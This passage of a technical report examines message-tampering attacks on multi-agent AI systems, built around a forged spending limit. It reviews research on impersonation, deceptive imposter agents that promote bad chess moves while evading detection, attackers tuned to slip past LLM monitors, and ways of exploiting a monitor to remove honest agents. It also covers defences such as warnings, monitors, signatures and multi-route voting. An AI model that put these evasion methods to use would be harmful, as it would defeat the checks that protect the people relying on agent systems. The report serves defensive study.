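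An agent doing its job resembles the second case, because nobody asks the purchasing agent whether the planner's last message fits the earlier ones. Even if the agent could tell, it would seldom show this ability. The experiment also replaced whole replies, and an attacker who changes only one figure leaves little difference in style to detect.

### False cues

Longer transcripts of agents at work show how unreliably models can recognize their own writing. Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written a series of attempts to repair software. With one wording of the question, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on its own work and its accuracy on other models' work averaged 80 percent. On ordinary chats, it did hardly better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything in the software transcripts, including most of its own successful repairs.

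Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it remembered the whole thinking process behind a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Formatting also misled models. The test software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that someone else had written those messages. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

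Similar cues could mislead a receiver on a link. The planner's messages might look forged if a legitimate gateway adds a header to them, and a competent, well-formatted forgery might look genuine. The rebuilt attack by Lun and colleagues copies the format of intercepted messages, which may already make its forgeries look genuine, but they did not measure suspicion.

### Agents that check identity

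Agents can also be told to verify who is writing. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) simulated one agent that held private information and another that tried to obtain it through applications such as email and Messenger. A language model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions based on earlier attempts, then did the same for the defender's.

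The attacks developed from direct requests into impersonation and forged consent, in which the attacker claims that the person concerned has agreed. The defences became strict procedures for verifying identity. Zhang and Yang measured leak velocity, which is 100 percent if the defender reveals everything in its first action and 0 if it reveals nothing. With GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, the improved attacks produced a leak velocity of 76.0 percent. The first improved defence cut this to 2.5 percent, new attacks raised it to 42.2 percent, and a second defence cut it to 7.1 percent.

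Instructions to check identity can therefore make a large difference, at least until the attacker adapts. But the measure counts only leaks, so a defender that refused every request would score perfectly. The attacker was also a participant making false claims about itself, whereas a message forged on an altered link arrives under the planner's correct name and through the planner's usual channel. Comparing the claimed identity with the sender's account would show no mismatch.

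### The chess experiment

Warning agents about a possible traitor has a drawback that most tests of defences miss because they always include an attack. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, May 2026) measured this drawback in chess. A chess program can score every decision, so the researchers could compare groups even when nobody was deceiving them.

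Four agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro played together against Stockfish, a chess program set to about the strength of a national-level player. At each turn, Stockfish gave them four possible moves of different quality without indicating how good each one was. Each agent first analysed one of the moves and graded it. All four then read the analyses and recommended a move, and finally they voted. The agents saw the current position but no earlier moves or discussions.

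In some games, one agent per turn was an imposter told to promote a weak move. It studied its assigned move honestly in private, then published a false grade with an invented justification and argued for a move that was bad but not absurd. An automated search had developed the imposter's strategies over several rounds, selecting for damage and for avoiding detection. In other games, the researchers replaced one agent with a weaker but honest model. They ran each version with and without a warning that one of the agents might be an imposter.

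The table gives the median final score over 20 games in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A positive score means the agents had the better position at the end. A Gemini agent playing alone scored 0.

| Group | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest agent | +91 | +64 |
| Imposter with early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| Imposter with the strongest strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

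With no imposter present, the warning worsened the group's play by about 150 centipawns, or a pawn and a half. Le Mercier and colleagues found that the agents treated the possibility of an imposter as a certainty. They accused honest agents, and when a weak player was present they accused that player. Some accused themselves, with reasoning such as "since I generated that absurd reasoning, I must have been the imposter". Warned agents also produced 57 percent more reasoning text per turn.

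The evidence for extra reasoning is stronger than the evidence for worse chess. Warned and unwarned groups of honest agents differed clearly (p < 0.001), but that test combined four statistics, including the amount of reasoning at the vote. The share of turns on which the group chose the best move fell only from 69.1 to 66.9 percent. With at most 400 decisions in each condition, chance could easily produce that difference of about nine moves.

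Medians of 20 games also vary a lot. For the strongest imposter against an unwarned group, the median was −284.5 but the mean was −58.9. The warned group scored higher with that imposter than with no imposter, which is hard to explain except by chance or some other difference between the conditions. The warning probably did lower scores, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

In the rows with imposters, the warned groups did better, by 188 centipawns for the early strategies and 429.5 for the strongest. The comparison isn't clean, because imposters in the unwarned groups could be assigned any move, while those in the warned groups always received a good move and had to argue against it. Le Mercier and colleagues report that attempts to argue for a bad move never succeeded. The imposters in the warned groups should therefore have been more dangerous, so this difference probably doesn't explain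 the warning's benefit.

All of this concerns members of the group, whereas an agent-in-the-middle attacker alters messages from honest ones. An imposter keeps to its own story, but a planner whose message the attacker has altered still works from the 2,000-dollar limit and may repeat it later. The purchasing agent could then notice the contradiction, so the attacker has to stay on the link and alter that message too.

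The design also gave agents no way to check a sender's messages against its past behaviour, because nobody could see earlier turns. The four names stayed the same throughout a game, but in most conditions the imposter took a different one at random each turn. In the games with a weak player, a different model (a version of Grok) wrote under one of the four names. Warned agents accused it because its chess was poor, but they could not have known that the author had changed.

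Le Mercier and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the agents themselves ran on, complete records of the discussions and asked it to pick out the imposters. It still missed 61 percent of them, and about three in ten of its accusations were false. Its most common error was to accept an agent as honest because the agent argued in good faith for a plausible move.

### Giving way to colleagues who are wrong

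A receiver that notices something odd may still go along with the others. Le Mercier and colleagues cite *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) among the studies in which agents abandoned correct answers under pressure from their peers. In their own experiment, some agents recommended the best move while the majority preferred another. The table shows how often, in percent, such an agent eventually voted with the majority, and how often the vote corrected a wrong majority.

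| Group | Agent with the best move gave way | Vote corrected a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no warning | 30.8 | 5.9 |
| Honest, warning | 38.2 | 7.3 |
| Strongest imposter, no warning | 65.0 | 2.0 |
| Strongest imposter, warning | 24.2 | 11.4 |

Even among honest agents, nearly a third of those who were right abandoned their answer. An imposter roughly doubled that share, but the share was lowest in the warned group with an imposter. The numbers of cases are probably small, since 4 out of 13 gives 30.8 percent. In the last two rows, the imposters' assignments also differ in the same way as before.

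Reassurance had a larger effect than the warning. In one version with four honest agents and no warning, a separate detector told each agent, almost always correctly, that none of its colleagues looked suspicious. The share of agents that gave up the best move rose from 31 to 85 percent. Some agents had taken the assurance that their colleagues were honest to mean that they were also competent, and concluded that the majority must be right. A label confirming that a message came from the planner could similarly make the purchasing agent less willing to question a limit that the planner got wrong.

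Discussion still helped against ordinary mistakes. A single agent made nine severe blunders in its 20 games, and the group of four made none. Replacing one member with a weak player worsened the group's play by 107 centipawns, a change the researchers could not distinguish from chance, while the early imposter worsened it by 314. The other agents could apparently correct the weak player's poor reasoning, whereas the imposter had designed its argument to withstand their scrutiny.

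The experiments on altered messages had mixed results. Discussion spread the false rule in the giraffe debate, but in AutoGen's complete graph, a speaker who had also read the correct analysis seems often to have stopped the error from spreading. Discussion is more likely to expose an error when a participant has independent evidence and retains it until the decision.

### Whether to tell agents to be suspicious

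Taken at face value, the chess scores show how common attacks would have to be for a general warning to pay. Let p be the share of games with an imposter. The warning gains G centipawns in those games and loses C in the others, so it breaks even when

p · G = (1 − p) · C, which gives p = C / (C + G)

With C = 151.5, the warning breaks even when 45 percent of games contain an early imposter (G = 188), or when 26 percent contain one of the strongest (G = 429.5). These thresholds are rough, because medians don't strictly combine in this way and the gains are uncertain for the reasons already given. But altered messages are presumably much rarer than one in four on any link that a company would keep using, so a standing warning seems likely to do more harm than good in routine work.

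A more measured warning did better in the experiments with edited conversations. Wang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its replies might have been inserted, but that it should continue as normal if they sounded like its own. The model then detected replies that opposed its preferences 24 to 28 percentage points more often, and resisted them 17 to 45 points more often. But when the earlier reply was genuine, the model wrongly abandoned it in 12 percent of conversations, up from 1 percent without the warning.

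The balance also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suspicious chess agents still had to choose a move, so their doubts could only distort the choice. A purchasing agent can hold an order until it is confirmed. If it holds one order in eight for five minutes, the company loses little, and preventing a single overspend of 17,000 dollars could outweigh many such delays. An agent that handles thousands of urgent messages a day could not pause that often.

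A narrower instruction might avoid much of the paranoia. It could tell the purchasing agent to compare each new limit with the last one it received for the same purchase, and to ask finance directly if the limit has risen. The agent would then be looking for a specific change and could check it without relying on the compromised link or judging whether its colleagues are honest. The experiments described here tested only general warnings and identity checks, so the benefit of such a rule is a reasonable guess. The rule would not help if an attacker altered the first message about a purchase, because the agent would have no earlier limit to compare.

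## Separate monitors that inspect messages

A general warning can make the purchasing agent treat genuine messages from other agents as suspect. A company can instead leave its agents' instructions unchanged and add a monitor, which is separate from the receiver and inspects messages for tampering. In most experiments the monitor is a language model that judges each message, a method called LLM-as-a-judge.

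### What a monitor sees and is asked

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* includes the full instruction for one such monitor. The monitor receives a description of the system's task, the message, and a profile of the sender. It checks whether the message fits the sender's profile, is relevant to the task, and has safe content. It outputs 1 if it finds malicious content or tampering, and 0 otherwise.

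Suppose the planner's role, according to its profile, is to pass on managers' purchase requests. A message from the planner announcing a new company policy doesn't fit that profile, and a request for the company's supplier list doesn't fit the task of buying chairs. A spending limit of 20,000 dollars fits both the profile and the task, and it doesn't look unsafe.

The monitor could still catch the false limit just by comparing it with the manager's original figure, if the task description contained that figure and had reached the monitor by a path the attacker did not control.

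This monitor also doesn't receive earlier messages, so it can't detect when the planner contradicts itself or changes its writing style. A developer could give it the conversation's history, but it would then have to process much more text for every message.

### Where a monitor sits and what follows a flag

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes several places to put a monitor. It can run beside a single agent and check what that agent sends and receives. It can also run on a gateway that all messages pass through, or receive a copy of all traffic without being in the message path.

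A monitor can detect tampering on a link only if it reads the message after the attacker has changed it. A monitor that checks only the planner's outgoing messages reads the genuine limit of 2,000 dollars, while one that checks the purchasing agent's incoming messages reads the same text the agent receives. A monitor on a gateway misses any change made further along the path.

A monitor that only receives copies of messages adds no delay, but the purchasing agent may have placed the order before the alarm arrives. Gosmar and Dahl leave the response to a separate coordinator agent, which can revoke an agent's access or quarantine the agent. A monitor that inspects messages before delivery can block them, remove the suspicious part or ask a person to decide.

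Blocking the message stops the purchasing agent from acting on the false limit but does not give it the true one. If that message was its only source for the limit, the agent buys no chairs. An attacker who only wants to stop the work therefore succeeds whether the agent obeys the message or the monitor blocks it.

### How many altered messages a monitor flags

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026, measured how often altered messages got past its monitor. The monitor ran on Llama-3.1-70B, the same model the agents used. The researchers tested it on their rebuilt version of the attack by He and colleagues, with both goals, and on AutoInject's inserted errors. The table gives the range of these rates, in percent, across three topologies and six sets of tasks.

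| Attack | Messages that passed the monitor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-middle, targeted | 29.6–48.5 | 47.6–81.8 |
| Agent-in-the-middle, denial of service | 12.1–31.9 | 62.2–84.6 |
| AutoInject | 61.7–76.9 | 16.6–36.5 |

The monitor flagged more than half of the messages in the targeted attack and more than two thirds in the denial-of-service attack. The system evidently still delivered flagged messages when the attacks' success rates were measured. On biology questions in the chain, for example, only 20.7 percent of the denial-of-service messages passed the monitor, but the attack succeeded 84.6 percent of the time.

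The same model therefore often followed such messages as a receiver but flagged them as a monitor. Similarly, in the experiments with edited conversations, models detected replaced replies far more often when they were asked to look for them, and a separate monitor ensures that a model is always asked to look.

The researchers call their measure "stealthiness" and explain only that the monitor checks all the communication messages. If the total includes messages that the attacker never touched, the figures mix detection with false alarms.

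They also don't report a false alarm rate, the share of legitimate messages that the monitor flags. The monitor flagged only 23 to 38 percent of AutoInject's messages, so it didn't flag everything, but a false alarm rate of 10 or 20 percent would be compatible with these results.

The rebuilt attack is also easy to recognise, because its messages argue openly for refusing the task or changing the answer. An attacker that the researchers trained to avoid detection got 67.5 to 82.6 percent of its messages past the same monitor, a far higher share than the rebuilt attack. Using GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor made little difference to that result.

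### Reading a model's attention instead of its answer

*To trust or not to trust* proposes a monitor that feeds the message to a language model and measures how the model processes it, without prompting the model for a judgment.

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As it processes each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much the earlier token influences the result. Many components called heads each calculate their own weights in parallel, and the model repeats this process in each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers used, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

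The monitor gives the model an agent's profile, the task and the earlier messages, followed by the new message. For each head h in each layer l, it reads the weights α₁ to αₙ that the last token gives to the n tokens of the new message. It combines them into a geometric mean:

A(l, h) = (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging A(l, h) over the 32 layers leaves one number for each head, so 32 numbers describe the whole message. Six small statistical models (logistic regressions) each turn these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. A score estimates the probability that the message has one particular fault:

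- It is factually wrong.
- It contradicts itself.
- It is irrelevant to the context.
- It is biased.
- It is unclear.
- It is badly written.

The researchers trained the six models on more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message had exactly one of these faults. If any score exceeds its threshold, the monitor removes the message. The factual score was the least reliable, because 33 percent of messages without a factual error also exceeded its threshold. In doubtful cases, the monitor therefore uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the facts with a web search.

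The attention weights can come from a model other than the receiver. This is useful when the receiver is a closed model, because a company that rents one usually can't see its attention weights.

The researchers tested the denial-of-service version of the attack in Camel on four sets of tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B agents arranged in a chain, a tree and a complete graph. The monitor caught 79.5–87.1 percent of the malicious messages. In attack-free runs that reached the right answer, it flagged 6.7–9.6 percent of messages. The monitor reduced the attack's success rate from 73.5–94.6 percent to 14.1–24.8 percent.

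A language model that rated the same six qualities in words did worse, catching 52.9 to 67.7 percent of the malicious messages with a false-alarm rate of 4.2 to 10.1 percent. The attention method also worked when GPT-4o powered the agents and Llama-3.1-8B still supplied the attention weights. It caught about 80 percent of the altered messages and cut attack success from 89.7 to 15.9 percent on physics questions and from 87.6 to 20.4 percent on mathematics problems.

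The monitor's false alarms lowered accuracy when there was no attack. The researchers write that the drop is less than 2 percent in every setting, but their results show error rates rising by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. The largest increase was on programming tasks in the complete graph, from 28.7 to 32.8 percent.

These results cover only attempts to make the system refuse its task, and an instruction to refuse is likely to score low on relevance. None of the six qualities concerns who sent the message. The false limit of 20,000 dollars is relevant, clear, consistent and well written, and no web search can reveal what the manager decided. The method may therefore do much worse against a changed figure.

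They also did not test an attacker who writes messages to evade this monitor. They argue that such an attacker would need access to the monitor's scores, but Llama-3.1-8B is a public model, so keeping the scores private offers limited protection.

The monitor also tracks how often it flags each agent's messages, and removes an agent if it flags more than 80 percent of them over the latest 20 tasks. This rule identified every agent under attack and removed none in attack-free runs, and the attack success rate fell to 2.5 percent or less.

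However, in an agent-in-the-middle attack, the removed agent is honest and the attacker remains on the link. An attacker could even exploit this to get a chosen agent removed. An attacker who alters one message in ten would never reach the 80 percent threshold through those alterations alone.

### Whether a monitor can tell that a message doesn't fit its sender

Gosmar and Dahl built a prototype, Sentinel, for a travel-planning system and tested it on 1,000 synthetic messages. Half were attacks of five kinds, including 200 prompt injections and 50 identity attacks such as impersonation. The other half were harmless but deliberately difficult, such as messages that quote an attack or discuss a security flaw.

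With Gemma 4 12B as the judge, Sentinel caught 419 of the 500 attacks and flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. It caught all 180 attacks that the researchers rated easy, but only 93 of the 135 they rated hard.

Gemma flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks, but labelled only 8 of them as identity attacks and most of the others as prompt injections. It seems to have relied more on the requests in the messages than on the claimed sender. The label matters if it determines the response. For example, a company might replace the sender's login keys after a suspected impersonation, but that would do nothing about an instruction hidden in a web page.

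A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, missed 41 of the 50 identity attacks and caught only 217 of the 500 attacks overall, with 11 false alarms. Part of the difference came from the thresholds, because Qwen gave lower risk scores than Gemma for similar messages. Gosmar and Dahl chose a new threshold using half of the messages and applied it to the rest, where Qwen's detection rate rose from 39.7 to 68.9 percent and its false alarm rate from 1.6 to 4.1 percent. A threshold that suits one model can therefore greatly understate how well another can detect attacks.

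Sentinel also has a simple behavioural check that looks for bursts of messages, repeated probing and unusual message lengths. On 100 longer conversations, this check missed all ten in which the sender switched partway through and flagged all 25 harmless ones in which somebody repeated a legitimate question. A set of fixed text patterns caught the ten switches, but these patterns match suspicious phrases, not a change of sender. The researchers did not run the language models on these conversations, and none of their tests involved altering a message in transit.

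Another experiment comes closer to testing fit alone, because its fake messages contained nothing harmful. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that hides a system's topology from spies by adding fake messages between agents, and tests whether a spy could filter the fakes out of a transcript.

Cheung and colleagues scored each filter by F1, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect filter. A language model acting as judge scored 0.39, which they describe as only slightly better than chance. A second filter removed the messages least similar to the task and scored 0.53. The researchers gave it the exact number of fakes, and it removed that many messages, so roughly 53 percent of those it removed were fake and the rest were genuine.

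The test was unusually hard because the defence uses the supposed sender's own model to write each fake, drawing on that agent's real output and imitating its usual format. An outside forger would have to guess much of this. The fakes were also designed not to change the receiver's behaviour, so the judge could not look for a harmful request. The result suggests that a monitor has few clues that a message is fake when it matches its supposed sender in role, style and format, but it doesn't show how well a monitor would detect an attacker's forgeries.

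### False alarms and running costs

Lun and colleagues compared a judge model with their own method, which sends copies of a message over several routes. Across four topologies in AutoGen and Camel, the judge reduced average attack success to between 0.0 and 0.4 percent. It blocked no benign outputs in AutoGen, but in Camel it blocked 10.2 percent of them on MMLU, 40.9 percent on HumanEval and 44.2 percent on MBPP.

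In Camel, the judge therefore did more harm on programming tasks than the attack it was meant to stop. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on an average of 27.5 percent of MBPP tasks and 37.0 percent of HumanEval tasks.

Lun and colleagues do not explain the difference between the frameworks. It may arise because Camel has one agent instruct another in conversation, and the judge may flag ordinary instructions as an attack. They don't publish the judge's prompt, and a better one might have caused fewer false alarms. They also had an interest in the outcome, because the judge was an alternative to their own proposal.

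In MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge only partly prevented the attack and raised token use to 35 times the normal level. Reading each message one extra time should take far fewer tokens than that, so the judge may have run repeatedly or made agents redo blocked work, but the study does not give a cause.

A monitor can also be too slow to use. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, Gemma took about 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, which they consider too slow for checking interactive messages before delivery. In *To trust or not to trust*, the prompted judge took 11.7 seconds per message and the attention method took 0.4 seconds. The attention method is faster because the model only reads the message and does not write an assessment.

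Checking a message against fixed text patterns takes well under a millisecond, but it adds little to a good model. In the Sentinel test, the patterns caught only 130 of the 500 attacks, and all 130 were easy. Adding the patterns to Gemma caught no further attacks and produced 27 more false alarms.

### What an alarm is worth when tampering is rare

Most of these tests contain a large share of malicious messages, whereas a working link might carry very few. Suppose an attacker alters 1 message in 1,000, and a monitor catches 60 percent of altered messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 messages, the monitor would catch 60 of the 100 altered ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only 60 of its 5,055 alarms, or about 1.2 percent, would be correct.

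In general, if p is the share of altered messages, r the share of them that the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = r · p / ( r · p + f · (1 − p) )

The table shows the same calculation for the measured monitors, assuming 1 in 1,000 messages is altered. For the two monitors in *To trust or not to trust*, the calculation uses averages over all topologies and tasks.

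| Monitor | Attacks caught (percent) | Legitimate messages flagged (percent) | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 5 | about 80 |
| Prompted judge, *To trust or not to trust* | 61.6 | 7.2 | about 120 |
| Attention scores, *To trust or not to trust* | 84.1 | 7.6 | about 90 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Gosmar and Dahl | 83.8 | 11.4 | about 140 |
| Qwen3 8B, Gosmar and Dahl | 43.4 | 2.2 | about 50 |

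The attacks differ between the studies, so the table can't be used to rank the monitors. It does show how strongly the false alarm rate affects the chance that an alarm is correct. Qwen caught about half as many attacks as Gemma, but its alarms were more than twice as likely to be correct.

Researchers often choose thresholds without considering what share of messages are altered. *To trust or not to trust* sets each threshold by a rule that amounts to maximising r − f, where r is the share of altered messages caught and f is the share of legitimate messages flagged. This rule accepts flagging up to one more percent of legitimate messages to catch one more percent of altered ones. If 1 message in 1,000 is altered, that allows up to 999 extra false alarms for each extra altered message caught.

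At this rate, a monitor that catches 60 percent of altered messages could flag no more than about 0.06 percent of legitimate ones for half of its alarms to be correct. None of these studies is large enough to establish a false alarm rate that low. Even if Gemma had flagged none of the 500 harmless messages, its actual false alarm rate could have been as high as about 0.6 percent.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of messages in a task. If a legitimate order involves five messages and the monitor has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 23 percent of such orders will trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵).

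Whether this is acceptable depends on how the company handles the alarms. If finance spends five minutes on each of the 5,055 alarms in the example, the checks take about 420 hours. Preventing 60 overspends of 17,000 dollars each would save about a million dollars, which could easily justify the work. If the monitor instead blocks flagged messages automatically, the company loses 4,995 legitimate messages.

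A company can raise the share of alarms that are correct by inspecting only messages that an attacker would have reason to alter. If 1 in 50 messages that set a spending limit were altered, about 20 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. But a changed limit can look ordinary, so the monitor would probably catch far fewer than 60 percent of these changes unless it also had the manager's original request.

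## Signatures and multiple routes as proof that a message is unaltered

Software can check whether the purchasing agent received exactly the text that the planner sent. This requires no understanding of the text, whereas a monitor has to judge whether a spending limit of 20,000 dollars looks suspicious. The planner's software can sign the message with a secret key or send copies over several routes for the receiver to compare. Both methods catch a changed limit however plausible it looks, but neither shows that the planner's original limit was right.

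### One altered sentence

Suppose the planner writes, "Spend no more than 2,000 dollars in total." A hash function turns this sentence into a digest, a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that Lun and colleagues use, produces 256 bits for any text, and changing one character gives an entirely different digest. The planner's software sends the digest with the sentence. The purchasing agent's software recomputes the digest from the sentence it receives and compares the two.

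This catches a transmission error but not an attacker. SHA-256 is public and uses no secret, so an attacker who changes 2,000 to 20,000 can compute the digest of the new sentence and send that too. The two digests match, and the purchasing agent accepts the false limit.

A signature adds a secret. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for protecting instructions to robots, gives the usual definition, which consists of three procedures:

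(sk, pk) = KeyGen()

σ = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1 or 0

KeyGen creates a secret key sk, which only the planner's software holds, and a matching public key pk, which anyone may have. Sign computes the signature σ from sk and the message m. Verify returns 1 if σ is valid for m under pk, and 0 otherwise. The scheme is secure if an attacker with realistic computing power can't produce a valid signature for a new message, even after obtaining signatures on other messages it chose.

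| What the purchasing agent receives | Digest check | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 dollars, with the planner's value | Passes | Passes |
| 20,000 dollars, with the planner's value | Fails | Fails |
| 20,000 dollars, with a value the attacker computed | Passes | Fails |

The purchasing agent's software must get the planner's public key from a source the attacker doesn't control. If the key arrives over the compromised link, the attacker can replace it with their own public key and sign the false limit with the matching private key.

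The software must also require a signature on every message from the planner. Otherwise the attacker can delete the signature and deliver the altered sentence as an unsigned message. The sign-c scheme in *Rewriting the Response Path* solves both problems by installing the public key and the signing rule before any traffic arrives. An attacker on the link can still refuse to forward messages, but the receiver will notice.

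### Keeping the key away from the model

If the planner's secret key were in its context, an injected instruction could get the model to print it. Lun and colleagues argue that signatures suit agent systems poorly, partly because models tend to leak secrets in this way and partly because issuing, storing and replacing keys across many organisations takes work.

The leak is avoidable because the model doesn't have to sign the message. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, ordinary code signs the message after the model has written it. The researchers checked every request to a model, and none contained the key.

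An agent that can't read the signing key can still send false text to the code that signs messages. *PCM*, which uses a separate signing service, therefore attaches records of the agent's tool calls so that the receiver can check some of the agent's claims. If the purchasing agent reported an order for $1,900, the message would include the log entry for that order. A result reported by the agent's own process is treated only as an unverified claim by the agent.

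Sender and receiver can also share one secret key and use it to compute a message authentication code, such as HMAC. This stops an outsider on the link from forging messages, but anyone who can check the code can also forge it, so it doesn't prove which of the two wrote the message. Chen and colleagues used a shared HMAC key in their main runs. They then re-signed the stored messages with Ed25519, a standard signature scheme, and repeated all 832 checks, with the same verdicts. They also changed one byte in each of 900 test copies, and every copy failed the check.

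### Old messages with valid signatures

A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying the planner's order for twelve chairs, because the signature will still be valid next week. To prevent replays, the planner's software puts a sequence number in the text before signing it. If message 41 arrives twice, the purchasing agent's software discards the second copy, and an attacker who changes the number to 42 invalidates the signature. A gap in the numbers also reveals a dropped message, but only once a later one arrives. If the attacker drops a cancellation and everything after it, the purchasing agent sees no gap. A timestamp helps detect delayed messages.

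Chen and colleagues sign a task identifier and a nonce, a value meant for one task only, while sign-c uses the session and turn number. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) tested a related protection by replaying a single-use opening exchange 20 times against a running system, which rejected every attempt in about two milliseconds. Because this check follows a fixed rule and gives the same answer every time, 20 trials are stronger evidence here than they would be for a language model's judgment.

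### Relays that change the text for good reasons

A signature covers a message's exact bytes, so any change breaks it, even a harmless one. For example, if a gateway receives a structured message with the fields "item" and "limit" and forwards them in the opposite order, the signature fails even though the meaning is the same.

For structured data, sender and receiver can agree on a canonical form in which the same content always produces the same bytes, for example by sorting the fields by name and removing optional spaces. Both sides convert the message to this form before signing or checking it. *AuthGuard-R* adds that two different instructions must never have the same canonical form. A2A has no integrity fields for messages, but it already uses a canonical format for signing agent cards. Chen and colleagues suggest using the same format for signed requirements.

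*Rewriting the Response Path* describes a signature scheme for responses that travel from a language model to an agent through a relay that legitimately decrypts and reformats them. A component beside the model signs only the tool calls, their arguments and the reason the response ended, since these parts determine what the agent will do. When the signature also covered the surrounding prose, every response that the relay had reformatted was rejected.

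With the narrower signature, the scheme rejected all 411 altered coding responses in the test and accepted their originals. It also accepted all 694 ordinary responses from another set of tasks. The scheme added about 3 milliseconds of work, while the model took a median of 17.8 seconds to respond. However, the relay in this test only reordered fields and changed spacing. The test didn't include responses reassembled from a stream or converted between providers' formats.

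Leaving prose unsigned is a more serious limitation between agents, because one agent's request to another is often only prose. The planner would have to put the 2,000-dollar limit in a signed field, and the purchasing agent's software would have to take the limit from that field. If the purchasing agent's model also reads an unsigned sentence that gives the limit as 20,000 dollars, it may follow that sentence instead.

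If a relay summarises a message in its own words, putting the text in canonical form cannot keep the original signature valid. The relay could sign its summary, but then the purchasing agent has to trust the relay. It could instead forward the signed original with the summary, so that software can take the limit from the original. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes signed envelopes of this kind, which keep a message's content intact across several intermediaries. Including the original makes the message longer than the summary alone, though the developer could include only the few requirements that matter most.

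### Several routes instead of a key

*MIRROR*, the scheme by Lun and colleagues, needs no secret key. The sender's software transmits the same message over several routes, such as different gateways, message brokers or cloud regions, and the receiver accepts the version delivered by a strict majority of them.

The number of routes, k, is odd and written as 2t + 1. The full message and its digest travel over t + 1 routes, and the digest alone travels over the other t. With k = 5, t is 2, so three routes carry the planner's order with its 32-byte digest and two carry only the digest. The receiver needs at least three matching digests, then takes the message from any full route whose content matches that digest.

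Suppose an attacker controls two of the five routes and changes the limit on both. The attacker recomputes the digest, as before, so each of these routes looks consistent on its own. But the receiver gets two digests for 20,000 dollars and three for 2,000, and accepts 2,000. The full order went out over three routes, so at least one honest route carries it.

The same reasoning proves the scheme's general guarantee. Let c be the number of routes the attacker controls, and suppose c is less than k/2:

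1. The honest routes are a majority, and they all report the digest of the real message.
2. The attacker's routes are a minority, so no other digest can win.
3. The attacker could pair a false message with the winning digest, but the receiver would accept it only if it really had that digest. Finding a second text with a given SHA-256 digest is beyond any known method.
4. The attacker controls at most t routes, and t + 1 carry the full message, so an honest copy arrives.

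An attacker who controls three of the five routes has the majority, and at least one of those three carries a full message. The receiver then accepts the attacker's figure of 20,000 dollars and treats the two honest routes as faulty.

The principle is older than language models. Desmedt and Wang (2018), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited*, describe sending a message over 2c + 1 separate paths and taking a majority vote as the straightforward defence against an attacker who controls c of them. They trace the requirement to earlier work that includes *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission*, a paper on networks with faulty processors and lines, and cite a proof that 2c paths are not enough. For example, if two of four paths deliver the figure 2,000 and the other two deliver 20,000, the receiver cannot tell from the messages alone which figure is correct.

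That limit applies when sender and receiver have no keys. A receiver that can check signatures recognises an altered copy without comparing it with the others, so one honest route out of five is enough to deliver a signed order. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that signatures give a stronger guarantee and are the better choice where an organisation can already manage keys. However, if the attacker changes a signed message sent by a single route, the signature can't restore it, whereas the majority vote recovers the original without the planner resending it.

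A message gets through as long as no more than two of the five routes have failed or are under an attacker's control. The receiver requires a majority of all five routes, including any that deliver nothing, so an outage can block a message but never lets an attacker with a minority of routes get an altered one accepted. If the attacker controls two routes, all three honest ones must work. If each of those fails independently 1 percent of the time, about 3 percent of messages would fail to reach a majority (1 − 0.99³). With no attacker, at least three of the five routes would have to fail at once, which would happen about once in 100,000 messages.

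### When one provider carries several routes

The number of routes matters less than who controls them. If a single cloud provider runs all five routes, an attacker who breaks into it controls all five. The table shows what happens when the attacker takes over the provider with the most routes.

| Routes with each provider | Routes the attacker gains | Honest routes left | Real message wins |
|---|---|---|---|
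| 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 3 and 2 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Lun and colleagues therefore require that no provider, region or administrator control a majority of the routes. With an odd number of routes, two providers can never meet this requirement, because one always has the majority. If five routes are split 2-2-1 among three providers, the system survives the loss of any one provider but not of any two.

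A company may not know which routes depend on each other. Two gateways with different names could resell the same service, as in Crosley's example of a developer several intermediaries away from a model. All five routes could also pass through one gateway just before the purchasing agent, and that gateway could then change all five copies.

The experiments with *MIRROR* don't test this weakness. Lun and colleagues used five routes and reduced attack success to 0 percent in every framework and topology they tried, as long as the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes. In AutoGen's programming tasks, attack success was 0 percent with one or two compromised routes and 100 percent with three or more. As the researchers say, both results follow directly from the voting rule, so the experiment shows that the software counts votes correctly. The experiment provides no evidence that real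 providers fail independently, because all five routes shared one backend.

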